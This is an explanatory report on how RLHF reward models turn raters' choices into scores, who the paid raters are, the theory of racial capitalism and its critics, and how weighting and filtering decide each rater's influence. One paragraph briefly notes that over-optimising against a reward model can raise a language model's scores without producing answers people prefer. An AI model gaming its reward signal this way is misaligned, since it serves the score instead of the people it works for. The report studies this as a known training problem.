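# Whose judgements count in reward models: racial capitalism and the people who supply human feedback

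## How human preferences are turned into a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers call the people who make these judgements annotators, labellers or AI trainers. This report calls them *raters*, and calls the raters whose judgements go into a given model its *feedback pool*. Many raters are paid, at very different wages, in countries including the United States, Kenya, India and the Philippines. OpenAI set the standard method for RLHF in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT, and the success of ChatGPT soon afterwards spread it through the industry.

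A chatbot starts out as a base model, a language model that can continue a text and do little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences, giving his name and the dates of both his terms.

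Developers call this further training post-training, and today it has three main parts. In instruction fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of questions with good answers. Preference fine-tuning, for which RLHF is the dominant method, adjusts style, tone and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Its share of the computing power has grown quickly since late 2024, so RLHF is a smaller part of post-training than it was in early 2023. Raters' comparisons matter most where there is no answer key, for example in how a chatbot consoles someone or what it treats as offensive.

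### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert offers two possible answers. Answer A warmly calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests doing a single practice run and choosing one or two points to get across. Answer B bluntly says the user will be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The developer shows both answers to a rater, who picks A.

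A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice between them. In its simplest form, it doesn't include the rater's reasons. The rater may have found the chosen answer kinder or just liked it because it was longer, and a bias towards length is a known problem in RLHF. When several raters judge the same pair, the developer has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains.

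The developer next trains a reward model on a large collection of such comparisons. A reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe that number as representing, in effect, how preferable the answer is. No rater ever supplies such a number. Raters only choose between answers, and a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the choices to the scores:

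P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, a lead of two points 88%, and a lead of three points 95%. If A trails by one point, its chance is 27%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the chance, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

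Training uses the formula in reverse, because the developer has the choices and needs the scores. At first the reward model may score the two answers equally, giving each a 50% chance of being picked. The rater picked A, so the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to make that choice more probable, raising A's score relative to B's. Repeating this over the whole collection amounts to finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The adjustment is larger when the choice is less expected. If the model already gives A a 95% chance and the rater picks A, the adjustment is proportional to 0.05. If the rater picks B, it is proportional to 0.95, which is nineteen times as large.

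The formula has no term for the rater. Suppose 100 raters see the pair and 70 pick A. The lead that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 points. The lead is the same whether each rater would pick A seven times in ten, or 70 always want warmth and 30 always want bluntness. A developer can tell these two pools apart from records of who chose what, but not from the score.

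In the last stage, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no direct part in this stage, but their choices still affect it because the reward model applies the preferences it learned from them to prompts no rater has seen. If raters preferred warm answers to a question about a presentation, for example, that preference can also change an answer about a divorce. Because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, too much optimisation can raise the language model's scores without producing answers that people would prefer. Developers usually limit this by penalising the language model for moving far from how it behaved at the start of this stage.

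Two common variations change parts of this sequence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference comparisons. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model, which usually follows written principles when making the comparisons.

### Who is in the feedback pools

The best-known raters are crowdworkers, who take short tasks from an online platform, usually without an employment contract. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes general marketplaces, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, from platforms that specialise in data labelling, such as Surge AI and Scale AI's Remotasks. Much of its evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and the market has changed since. At that time, some Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that the platform belonged to Scale AI, whose clients included OpenAI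 and Meta. Some did not know what their labels were for, because the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

Outsourced staff work for a company that sells labelling as a service, and the developer deals with that company rather than with the rater. A smaller group of raters are credentialed experts, such as doctors who judge medical answers and lawyers who judge legal ones. All of these people may do the same task, clicking on the better of two answers, but the developer uses crowdworkers mostly for volume and doctors for knowledge that its own staff lack.

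Some raters are volunteers. On Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena exists mainly to rank models, so its users supply training feedback only when a developer trains on their votes.

Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of AI feedback that Coyne discusses, gives invited members of the public a more unusual role. A group chosen to be representative selects the written principles, and a language model then uses them to compare answers. The group's members need not compare any answers themselves, but setting the standard for the comparisons may matter more than making a few thousand of them.

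Figures for the size of a rater pool are rare, and one of the few recent ones became public because of a safety lapse. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms without those filters and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). These people, whom outside vendors had vetted, averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. The 50,000 figure gives an idea of the scale but is not an exact count of raters, because the platforms were also used for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output.

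Developers disclose much less about who supplies this feedback. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on whether they disclose 100 items of information. Twelve of the items concern how the developer acquires its training data, and the average score on these was 31%. IBM earned all twelve points, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none.

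Three of the twelve items directly concern raters: who supplies a developer's new human-made data, what instructions the suppliers get, and what the workers earn, where they are and what protections they have. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all three. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the company reports behind the index, quotes OpenAI's statement that "human trainers" provided some of the data for its o3 model, but gives no further detail about them. Anthropic disclosed somewhat more about Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists data-labelling services, paid contractors, users who had opted in and Anthropic's own teams, and credits the company with publishing wellbeing standards for crowdworkers. Anthropic withheld the rest as proprietary. Both companies have released several newer models since.

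A developer could get a perfect score on these items without disclosing the demographic make-up of its pool. To meet the location item, it has to name only the countries that hold at least a quarter of a supplier's workers, and the item on labour does not cover race, gender or age. A developer can also earn the point for labour practices by stating that it does not know what they are.

### Influence, standing, pay and value

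The question of whose judgements a reward model weights can mean four things. One is influence, the share of the training signal that comes from a given rater or group. If every comparison counts equally, influence is roughly proportional to volume, so a rater who supplies 2,000 of a million comparisons has about 0.2% of the influence. Developers can change that share by choosing whom to recruit, whose answers to discard and how to combine the rest.

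A rater has standing if their judgement counts as a reason for the developer even when the developer disagrees with it. Coyne separates three roles for raters. In the first, which Coyne calls extension, raters try to choose as the developer would, so a rater who departs from the developer's view has made a mistake, and the developer has no reason to let it stand. In the second, raters provide evidence, for example about whether a claim is true or whether a community would find a joke offensive, and a developer who ignores good evidence is being irrational. In the third, they have authority, a right to settle the matter because of who they are, somewhat as a jury does. Coyne argues that raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgement.

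Raters have no standing under extension, but they do under the other two roles, for a different reason in each. Real projects differ in the standing they give raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. For a paper published the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as treating their judgements as evidence. The same people could have supplied the same number of comparisons to both projects and had equal influence on each, but their standing would have differed.

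Privacy International reports that American raters might earn $10 to $25 an hour for a type of work that paid some Kenyan raters as little as $2. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't include wages, so, other things being equal, a choice by a rater earning $2 moves the scores as far as the same choice by a rater earning $25. If lower-paid raters have less influence, some other part of the process must link the two, such as the rules for filtering out raters.

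The fourth question concerns the people a model's answers are about, who may never have rated anything. Christian and colleagues had ten openly available reward models score every item in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" References to some identity groups, including Black people and Jews, received systematically low scores. The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may be the cause. Abusive text often names the people it abuses, so a reward model trained to score such text low may also score the names low. In that case, raters could produce the effect without being hostile to those groups.

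The answers to the four questions can differ within a single pool. A doctor may earn a high fee and still have no standing if the developer discards every verdict that conflicts with its own answer key. Low-paid crowdworkers may supply most of the comparisons and so have most of the influence. A well-paid pool that mirrors the population exactly could still produce a reward model that scores some groups of people below others.

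Racial capitalism is the thesis that capitalism develops through racial divisions, in which some groups count as worth less than others, rather than dissolving those divisions. Its claims need separate tests for influence, standing, pay and the value that models assign to groups, because evidence of inequality in one does not establish inequality in the others.

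## What racial capitalism says about the unequal value of people

### From apartheid to a general theory

"Racial capitalism" first became an important political idea in South Africa. Under apartheid, which lasted from 1948 to the early 1990s, the state assigned everyone to a race and used this to decide where people could live, what jobs they could hold and whether they could vote. The South African Communist Party and its ally, the African National Congress, planned to end white rule first and move to socialism later. Some critics on the left thought this plan would fail because white rule helped make South African business profitable.

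In 1972, the sociologist Harold Wolpe described how South African employers could pay many Black workers too little to support a household. These workers were migrants whose families stayed in rural areas, growing some of their own food and looking after children. Levenson and Paret recount in *The Three Dialectics of Racial Capitalism* that Wolpe saw apartheid as an attempt to keep this labour cheap even as the rural economies declined. Nearly half a million Black workers mined South Africa's gold, which made up more than half of world output, according to Verso's *Understanding Apartheid as a Consequence of Capitalist Development*.

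Wolpe never used the phrase "racial capitalism", but the historian Martin Legassick and the union organiser David Hemson did in their pamphlet *Foreign Investment and the Reproduction of Racial Capitalism in South Africa*, which the Anti-Apartheid Movement published in London in 1976. They wanted campaigners abroad to oppose the foreign support that apartheid relied on. They analysed the power of British capital, racial divisions within and between classes, the laws that excluded Black people, and the separate struggles of white and Black workers, but they did not define racial capitalism. The American sociologist Robert Blauner had used the phrase four years earlier, but only in passing.

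In 1983 a meeting of 800 delegates from 200 South African organisations led to a manifesto that named racial capitalism as the enemy. A year later, some delegates objected that the phrase seemed to imply support for a non-racial capitalism. Their objection exposed an ambiguity that remains, since "racial" may distinguish one kind of capitalism from others or describe all capitalism.

Cedric Robinson, an American political scientist, applied the term to all capitalism. In *Black Marxism* (1983), he argued that Europeans were already ranking one another by supposed race in the Middle Ages, and that capitalism developed on the basis of those rankings. England's industrial working class, for example, took shape while the English treated the Irish as a lower race. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to erode such divisions, but Robinson thought its tendency was "not to homogenize but to differentiate",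 by exaggerating regional and cultural differences until they became racial ones. Sociologists call this racialisation, the process by which a group comes to count as a race with supposedly fixed traits.

Levenson and Paret point out that Robinson leaves it unclear whether capitalism inherited races that Europeans already had or created them by turning regional and cultural differences into races. Passages in *Black Marxism* support both readings. The book uses the phrase "racial capitalism" only about half a dozen times, and few people noticed the book when it first came out. It was reissued in 2000, and the phrase became popular in the 2010s, alongside the Black Lives Matter protests.

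### Melamed's argument

By 2015, many scholars were citing Robinson without explaining how race and capitalism are connected. In *Racial Capitalism* (2015), Jodi Melamed, a literary scholar at Marquette University, explained the connection in a short argument with four steps.

Capital is wealth that its owners use to make more wealth, and it remains capital only while it keeps growing. Marxists call this growth "accumulation".

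Melamed next claims that accumulation works only through severe inequality between groups of people. Melamed's examples are business owners and workers who have only wages to live on, lenders and debtors, and conquerors who turn land into property and the people who lose it.

These relationships depend on what Melamed calls the "unequal differentiation of human value". Some people must lose land, health or security, and the arrangement lasts only if their losses matter less than other people's gains. The South African mines, for example, relied on men living apart from their families for long periods, which made sense to managers only if they valued a Black miner's family life less than a white miner's.

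Racism makes economic inequality look like a difference in human capacities. People see that one group does the hardest and worst-paid work, and they conclude that its members are naturally fit for it or capable of nothing better, when in fact the economy put them there.

The third step is the weakest. A person with no savings may accept a very low wage whatever anyone thinks of their worth, so severe inequality does not obviously depend on valuing people unequally. The Brooklyn Rail's *Beyond “Racial Capitalism”* (2020), a Marxist essay, suggests a possible connection. Feudal law openly ranked lords above serfs, so nobody had to explain why lords were richer. A modern labour contract treats employer and worker as legal equals, yet one ends up much richer. People who believe in equality need to explain this, and a belief that some races are inferior is one explanation. Another is that rich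 people work harder or did better at school. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect some justification for inequality, but does not show that it has to be racial.

Melamed uses the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore's definition of racism as the "production and exploitation of group-differentiated vulnerability to premature death", whether the state approves it or it happens outside the law. This definition identifies racism by its effects on people's lives rather than by attitudes. If a mining company gives its most dangerous jobs to one group and people in that group die younger as a result, the policy meets the definition even if no manager dislikes them.

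Gilmore also stresses that this happens across places that are politically separate but closely connected. Melamed builds on this, arguing that racism separates people from one another so that only the connections useful to capital remain. The Kenyan raters who did not know what their labels were for had this kind of connection to American technology companies. Their lack of information made it harder for them to question the terms or find others in the same position. Melamed adds that even programmes of inclusion can rank people by worth, which is relevant to feedback pools meant to be representative.

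### What the concept does not mean

Racial capitalism is a claim about the economic system, and it can hold where individual prejudice is absent. An employer with no racial opinions may still pay the going rate in a labour market where past exclusion has lowered wages. Evidence that a company's managers are free of prejudice therefore does not refute the theory. A manager's racist remark does little to support it, because a prejudiced manager may do a lot of harm without any help from the economic system.

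Class exploitation, in Marx's sense, means that employers pay workers less than the value their work adds. This can happen even when all the workers are of one race. Theorists of racial capitalism also want to explain why some workers get much worse terms than others and why some people lose their land or freedom without ever receiving a wage. The philosopher Nancy Fraser calls this unpaid taking expropriation. In her view, it makes ordinary wage labour profitable, as Go (2021) explains in *Three Tensions in the Theory of Racial Capitalism*.

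Colonialism is harder to separate from racial capitalism. It means rule by an outside power, which can extract wealth through taxes and land seizures as well as labour. *The Trap of “Capitalism”, Racial or Otherwise* (Bhambra and Holmwood, 2023) argues that colonialism explains more than racial capitalism does. In its account, chartered companies first seized land and traded in people, and European states later took over the colonies and taxed them. The paper argues that modern capitalism developed this way and that racial divisions resulted from it.

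Even so, racial capitalism and colonialism do not always occur together. South Africa governed itself under apartheid, so its Communist Party had to call the system "Colonialism of a Special Type" to make the label fit. Conversely, an American developer looking for raters can benefit from colonial history even if race plays no part in how it treats them, because colonial rule is one reason so many people in Kenya, India and the Philippines speak English.

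The legal scholar Nancy Leong (2013), in *Racial Capitalism*, uses the phrase differently, to mean the process of deriving social and economic value from another person's racial identity. A university does this if it fills its prospectus with photographs of its few Black students to look diverse. Leong is describing institutions that profit because a non-white identity has become valuable to them, whereas Melamed is describing people who lose out because others treat them as worth less. A developer that advertised the diversity of its feedback pool to win customers would fit Leong's definition, even if every rater had the same pay and influence. The rest of this report uses "racial capitalism" as Robinson and Melamed do.

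### Is the concept too broad?

Loïc Wacquant, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the phrase "racial capitalism" assumes what it ought to explain. In *The Trap of “Racial Capitalism”* (2023), he takes as an example a 2021 collection by the historians Destin Jenkins and Justin Leroy. They define racial capitalism as the process by which the main dynamics of capitalism become "articulated through race". Wacquant objects that "articulated" is the word that needs explaining.

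Jenkins and Leroy also hold that capital has never accumulated without existing racial inequality. Wacquant doubts this for cases such as South Korea, and adds that wars and cities have accompanied capitalism too, yet nobody concludes that we live under "military capitalism" or "urban capitalism". He responds to their claim that race makes capitalist inequality seem natural by arguing that universities do this more effectively, and suggests that perhaps we should be talking about "credential capitalism".

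Wacquant also complains that scholars apply the phrase "racial capitalism" both to slavery and colonial conquest, which force people into production, and to imprisonment and abandonment, which shut them out of it. Some writers treat American prisons as a way to profit from the labour of Black inmates. Wacquant replies that even in 2002, when private employment of prisoners was at its peak, fewer than 2,000 of 2.1 million inmates worked for private employers.

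Critics who call the concept ahistorical rely largely on the history of slavery. In 75% of the 55 slave societies for which the sociologist Orlando Patterson had suitable data, masters and slaves regarded each other as belonging to the same race. Wacquant (2023), in *Racial Capitalism Decoupled*, writes that African slaves and European indentured servants lived in almost the same conditions in Britain's North American colonies for over half a century. Masters began to insist on racial difference when they needed to divide their workforce to prevent rebellions. A theory that treats race and capitalism as inseparable has trouble explaining why the two came together at that point.

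Bhambra and Holmwood reply that Patterson's 55 societies are the wrong comparison. Many of those societies kept slaves for ritual or administrative purposes, or to display a ruler's power. Colonial plantation owners, by contrast, bought and sold people as commodities and worked them for profit. This reply defends a theory about European colonialism well, but it does not support a claim about capitalism everywhere.

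The objection applies mainly to Robinson's version and its later users, and mostly not to the South African writers, since they were describing one country at one time. Levenson and Paret end their history with a warning from the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who wrote in 1980, while discussing the South African debates, that racism "is not necessary to the concrete functioning of all capitalisms".

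Wacquant would rather measure the two halves of "racial capitalism" separately than ban the phrase. One scale would show how far a society leaves land, labour, money and public services to the market, and the other how far it treats group differences as natural. Wacquant puts the United States and South Africa high on both scales and Norway low on both. Canada scores high on race and low on markets, while Argentina is the reverse. These placements are judgements, not measurements, and some readers will doubt the one for Argentina. But with this scheme researchers would have to establish the role of race case by case, and it could be just as useful for comparing industries or companies.

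Defenders of the theory can answer that countries are the wrong unit. Norway may have little racial division at home while its shops sell clothes made by low-paid Asian workers. One difficulty with this reply, according to the sociologist Go, is that it assumes an American scholar's racial categories also make sense in Brazil or India, where people may divide themselves differently. *Revisiting “Racial Capitalism”* (Subrahmanyam, 2023) raises the same problem for the history of the Indian Ocean. The political theorist Michael Walzer offers a simpler explanation of the global pattern: most workers are not white because most people are not white. To answer Walzer, defenders would have to show that non-white people hold a larger share of the worst jobs than their share of the world's population.

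### Why race, and does capitalism need it?

Go finds three unresolved tensions in writing on racial capitalism. One concerns why race should matter more than other differences. Walzer argues that the most exploited workers in Russia may be Muslims, many of them literally Caucasian, so "religious capitalism" would be a better name for the Russian system. The Brooklyn Rail essay responds that race has never been only a matter of skin colour. The British treated the Irish as an inferior "Celtic" race, and the essay argues that a similar process is at work in China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. This reply works, but it makes the claim that capitalism is racial less specific, because more kinds of difference count as racial.

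Go also asks whether anyone needed a new concept. Robinson believed that Marxism could not account for race, but Marx wrote a good deal about slavery and colonialism. Go answers that Marx had a highly abstract theory of *capital*, which deals with wages, value and profit and hardly mentions race, and a separate theory of *capitalism*, which deals with how real economies developed and includes slavery and conquest. The idea of racial capitalism therefore has a gap to fill in the abstract theory. Wacquant, however, doubts that the phrase has added anything to what W. E. B. Du Bois, Eric Williams and Oliver Cromwell Cox had shown between the 1930s and the 1960s.

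Whether the link between race and capitalism is necessary or could have been otherwise remains unresolved, and Robinson's Marxist critics disagree about it. The Brooklyn Rail essay rejects Robinson's history but reaches an even stronger conclusion. It argues that before capitalism, Europeans mainly divided people by religion and kinship, and a person could change sides through conversion, adoption or marriage. A partial exception was the Spanish kingdoms that reserved certain offices for Christians of "pure blood". Race proper took shape in Virginia after a rebellion in 1676. Over the following decades, unfree labour for Europeans disappeared there while Africans remained enslaved. The colonists now saw freedom as the normal human condition, so they needed a reason why Africans did not have it.

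The essay claims that capitalism goes on producing race through competition. Firms that invest in machinery lay off workers, who then have to take whatever jobs they can find. Their desperation keeps low-wage industries going alongside the mechanised, better-paid ones. Employers use racial stereotypes to decide who is suitable for which jobs, and workers with better jobs use race to keep others out. The essay concludes that the phrase "racial capitalism" is redundant, because all capitalism is racial. It rejects Robinson's view that race came first, which would mean that capitalism might have begun somewhere without race and that the link between them was an accident of European history.

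The first half of this argument is convincing, because competition does keep creating unequal jobs and someone has to fill the bad ones. Go's objection applies to the second half. Employers could sort people by gender, religion or citizenship instead of race, and the essay itself names gender alongside race as one of the most common ways of doing so. Go therefore thinks it is much easier to show that capitalism needs *some* difference between groups of people than that it needs race. Society and Space's *Uneven and Combined* similarly holds that accumulation depends on low-paid work from people with fewer protections, and that race has usually marked out who those people are, though capitalism doesn't require it to.

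Others think the debate about necessity is irrelevant. Táíwò and Kofi Bright, replying to Walzer in 2020, grant that an exploitative economy without racism is imaginable. They say their theory is about the actual system, in which race and capitalism support each other. The political scientist Adolph Reed Jr. once objected to a similar argument on the grounds that unicorns are conceivable too.

De Genova (2023), in *A Racial Theory of Labour*, supports the stronger claim with history as well as theory. In 1860, the United States exported three-quarters of its cotton and supplied at least 70% of the raw cotton that British industry used. Wage labour in Manchester thus relied on slave labour in Mississippi. These figures are good evidence that slavery was important to industrial capitalism as it developed, but they cannot show that capitalism had to develop that way or that it still depends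 on racial hierarchy. Economic historians also disagree about slavery's overall effect. Wacquant cites Gavin Wright's conclusion that slavery made slave owners rich but did little for the American economy as a whole.

### A model of how racial categories keep inequality stable

If capitalism could use other differences, we still need to explain why it has so often used race. Kofi Bright, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism*, approach this with game theory. In their model, two people divide something worth 1, and each asks for 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. If the demands add up to 1 or less, both get what they asked for. If they add up to more, the deal fails and each gets a fallback payoff, which we can take to be 0.

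When people cannot tell one another apart, they tend to learn to ask for half. Suppose instead that half of them always ask for 2/3 and the rest for 1/3. Someone who asks for 2/3 gets it from a partner who asks for 1/3 and gets nothing from a partner who also asks for 2/3, for an average of 1/3. Someone who asks for 1/3 always gets 1/3. Everyone would do better if they all asked for 1/2.

Now suppose everyone has a visible label, yellow or blue. People can learn rules such as "ask blues for 2/3". Once all the yellows follow this rule, a blue who asks a yellow for 1/2 gets nothing, while one who asks for 1/3 gets it, which is half of what the yellow gets. Any single blue does best by conceding, so the arrangement lasts even if every blue thinks it unfair.

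A group can come out ahead by chance, but a group with a better fallback is more likely to, because it loses less if a deal fails. An employer who can easily hire someone else has this advantage over a worker who needs the money today.

The researchers used simulations to find out what kind of label serves a powerful group best. In each round, people could copy a more successful member of their own group, and the chance of copying rose with the difference in payoffs. When people also had a one in a thousand chance of switching labels at random each round, unequal treatment fell sharply. In another simulation, people had a 1% chance of copying someone from the other group, including their label. Discrimination between the labels vanished because blues could pass as yellows.

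A label also has to be easy to read. When members of the powerful group could choose between an accurate label and an error-prone one, they mostly learned to rely on the accurate one. The researchers also point out that a label children always take from their parents works like one that nobody can change, though they did not simulate inheritance separately.

Race has all three features: it is inherited, hard to change and easy to identify. Powerful groups have worked to preserve these features. Some European colonies had laws that barred subordinate groups from dressing like the elite, and under the American "one-drop rule" a person with any Black ancestry counted as Black.

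The model contains no firms, wages or investment, so it applies to a feudal estate as well as a factory. It can explain why race is useful for keeping inequality stable, but not why capitalism in particular should need it. Kofi Bright and colleagues accept this and say that other markers could also keep inequality stable. Their example is a society that ranks children by a test they can never retake. To score well, children must go to a school that admits only the children of parents who scored well.

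Citizenship is an even closer match, because most people get it from their parents, few can change it, and an employer can check it. An online platform can also sort workers by the country they live in, which is hard to change for anyone who cannot get a visa. Nationality and residence are therefore serious alternatives to race as explanations of inequality among raters in different countries.

### Three versions of the claim

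These arguments support claims of very different strength, and it helps to keep three of them apart when looking at feedback pools.

The weak version is only the claim that pay and status follow racial lines. For raters, this could mean that members of some racial groups earn less for the same task, have less influence on the reward model or have less standing with the developer. If none of these differed by race among raters doing comparable work, the claim would be false for those raters. It could also hold for pay but not for influence.

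A difference between countries is not enough to establish the weak version. If Kenyan raters earn less than American ones, but Black and white raters within the United States earn the same, the gap may be due to nationality rather than race. Defenders of the theory can reply that the division between rich and poor countries is partly racial because of colonial history. That may be right, but they need to say so before looking at the data, because otherwise any pay gap will seem to confirm the theory.

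The middle version includes a mechanism that produces the pattern. A plausible one combines Wolpe, Melamed and the bargaining model. People with few alternatives accept bad terms. Companies use race, or something closely tied to it, to decide who gets which terms. Managers and customers then take the resulting gap as a sign that some people are less able.

Each part of this claim could be false on its own. A researcher could submit identical work to a platform from accounts that differ only in the rater's name or country. If the accounts received the same tasks, pay and treatment, companies would not be using those markers. Or a company might pay one group less while treating its members as equally skilled and giving their judgements equal weight. The pay gap would then exist without the belief in unequal ability that Melamed describes.

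A pay gap may disappear once a researcher adjusts for what people in each country usually earn, but race could still have contributed to it. If past racial exclusion is one reason that local wages are low, the adjustment removes part of the effect being studied. The researcher would need historical evidence as well as pay data to determine whether this is the case.

The strong version is that capitalism *requires* racial inequality. Gilmore holds this view and expects capitalism to keep depending on racial hierarchy "no matter what". A capitalist economy that kept growing without any racial ranking would count against it. Defenders can answer possible counterexamples, such as Norway or Argentina, by pointing to the low-paid foreign workers who supply them. But if the unit of analysis is the whole world, there is only one case to study, and one case cannot show whether capitalism has to be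 racial or merely always has been. The strong version also becomes impossible to refute if its supporters count every substitute for race, from religion to test scores, as race.

Evidence about raters can't prove or disprove the strong version. If a developer gave every group of raters the same pay, influence and standing and still made a profit, that would show only that this one business can do without racial inequality. The wider economy that supplies its chips, electricity and customers might still depend on it. Severe racial inequality in every feedback pool in the industry would not prove the strong version either, because developers might be able to afford equal treatment and choose not to pay for it.

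## How recruitment, filtering and averaging set each rater's influence

Developers set each rater's influence by choosing whom to recruit, whom to remove later, how many comparisons each person supplies, and how to average the results. These choices can turn a near tie between two answers into a clear win without any rater changing their mind, though most of them look like quality control or bookkeeping.

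### The weighted loss

The loss on a comparison measures how badly the reward model predicted the rater's choice. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater picked. If the model gave that answer a 95% chance, the loss is 0.05. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 5% it is 3.0. Training makes the average loss as small as possible, so a rater's influence depends on how the developer takes the average. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, write it in a general form:

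L = (1/Z) Σ_i w_i (1/N_i) Σ_j loss_ij, with Z = Σ_i w_i

Here loss_ij is the loss on rater i's comparison j, and N_i is the number of comparisons that rater i made. Adding up a rater's losses and dividing by N_i gives that rater's average loss. The developer multiplies each average by a weight, w_i, adds up the results for all raters, and divides by Z, the sum of the weights, so that only the weights' relative size matters. Rater i's influence is therefore w_i/Z.

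If w_i is 1 for everyone, all raters have equal influence, however many comparisons they made. Sana and colleagues call this "one person, one voice". If w_i equals N_i, the two cancel out and every comparison counts equally. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which counts every comparison equally because it sums the loss over the whole collection regardless of who made each comparison. A developer can also set weights by group, for instance to make a pool match a national population.

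Recruitment determines whose judgements can enter the average, and filtering out a rater sets their weight to zero. If a group has no raters in the pool, no choice of weights can make up for its absence.

### A worked example

Imagine 100 raters who always compare a direct answer, X, with an answer full of caveats, Y. Group A has 70 raters, who make 100 comparisons each and choose X 80% of the time. Group B has 30 raters, who make 300 comparisons each and choose X 30% of the time. Group B is a minority of the raters but supplies 9,000 of the 16,000 comparisons.

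If every comparison counts equally, X's share of the choices is (0.8 × 7,000 + 0.3 × 9,000) / 16,000, or 51.9%. If every rater counts equally, X's share is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%, or 65%. If the developer gives each group half the weight, X's share is 55%. X's Bradley–Terry lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio of X's share to Y's.

| What counts equally | Group B's influence | X's share | X's lead in score |
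|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 56% | 51.9% | 0.08 |
| Each rater | 30% | 65% | 0.62 |
| Each group | 50% | 55% | 0.20 |

The last stage of RLHF can magnify even a lead of 0.08. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the language model's starting probability for each answer by exp(β × score), where β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β is 10 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. After training, it will give X 68% of the time if comparisons count equally, 88% if groups do, and 99.8% if raters do. In the last case, users who share group B's taste would almost never get the kind of answer they prefer.

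Giving each rater equal weight cuts group B's influence from 56% to 30% here, even though it sounds like the fairest rule. People who depend on the income from rating may well work longer hours. If group B were the lower-paid group, counting each comparison equally would favour it.

Removing raters can matter as much as the choice of weights. Suppose the developer prefers X and removes 20 of group B's raters for disagreeing, and the 10 who remain still choose X 30% of the time. Group B now supplies 3,000 of 10,000 comparisons. If every comparison counts equally, X's share rises from 51.9% to 65%, and its lead from 0.08 to 0.62. A real filter would probably remove the raters who chose Y most often, so the remaining group B raters would choose X more than 30% of the time and X's share would rise above 65%.

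Giving each group half the weight would keep X at 55% even after the removals. But each of group B's ten remaining raters would then have 5% of the influence, seven times as much as a rater in group A, so one careless person could distort the result.

Whether a developer should remove raters for disagreeing depends on why it asked for their judgements. Coyne describes two common checks on raters' work. A developer can compare their labels with "gold-standard" labels from its own staff, as OpenAI has done with a 75% agreement test. It can also measure how much raters agree with one another. Agreement with the developer is a sensible test if raters are meant to extend the developer's own judgement. If they are meant to represent what a population thinks, the developer should expect disagreement, and removing people for it discards some of the opinions it set out to collect.

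### Removing raters who contradict themselves

Removing raters for inconsistency seems more neutral than removing them for disagreement. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines inconsistency in two existing datasets. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were borderline by design.

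Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often one person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 36% of the similar pairs in PluriHarms. The figure for PRISM was 20% in the main analysis but about 55% in a robustness check, so it is much less certain.

They then studied 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. One rater scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases reflected no preference. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later, apparently because they had no opinion but wanted to cooperate.

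In another 14 cases, the researchers thought the rater had constructed a preference on the spot. One rater gave a score of 87 and later 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and then evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a genuine view that had not yet settled.

The researchers picked these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions cannot be generalised to all ratings. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to sort the cases. The cases still support the narrower claim that some responses are not preferences, and a developer who counts such responses gives influence to opinions that nobody holds.

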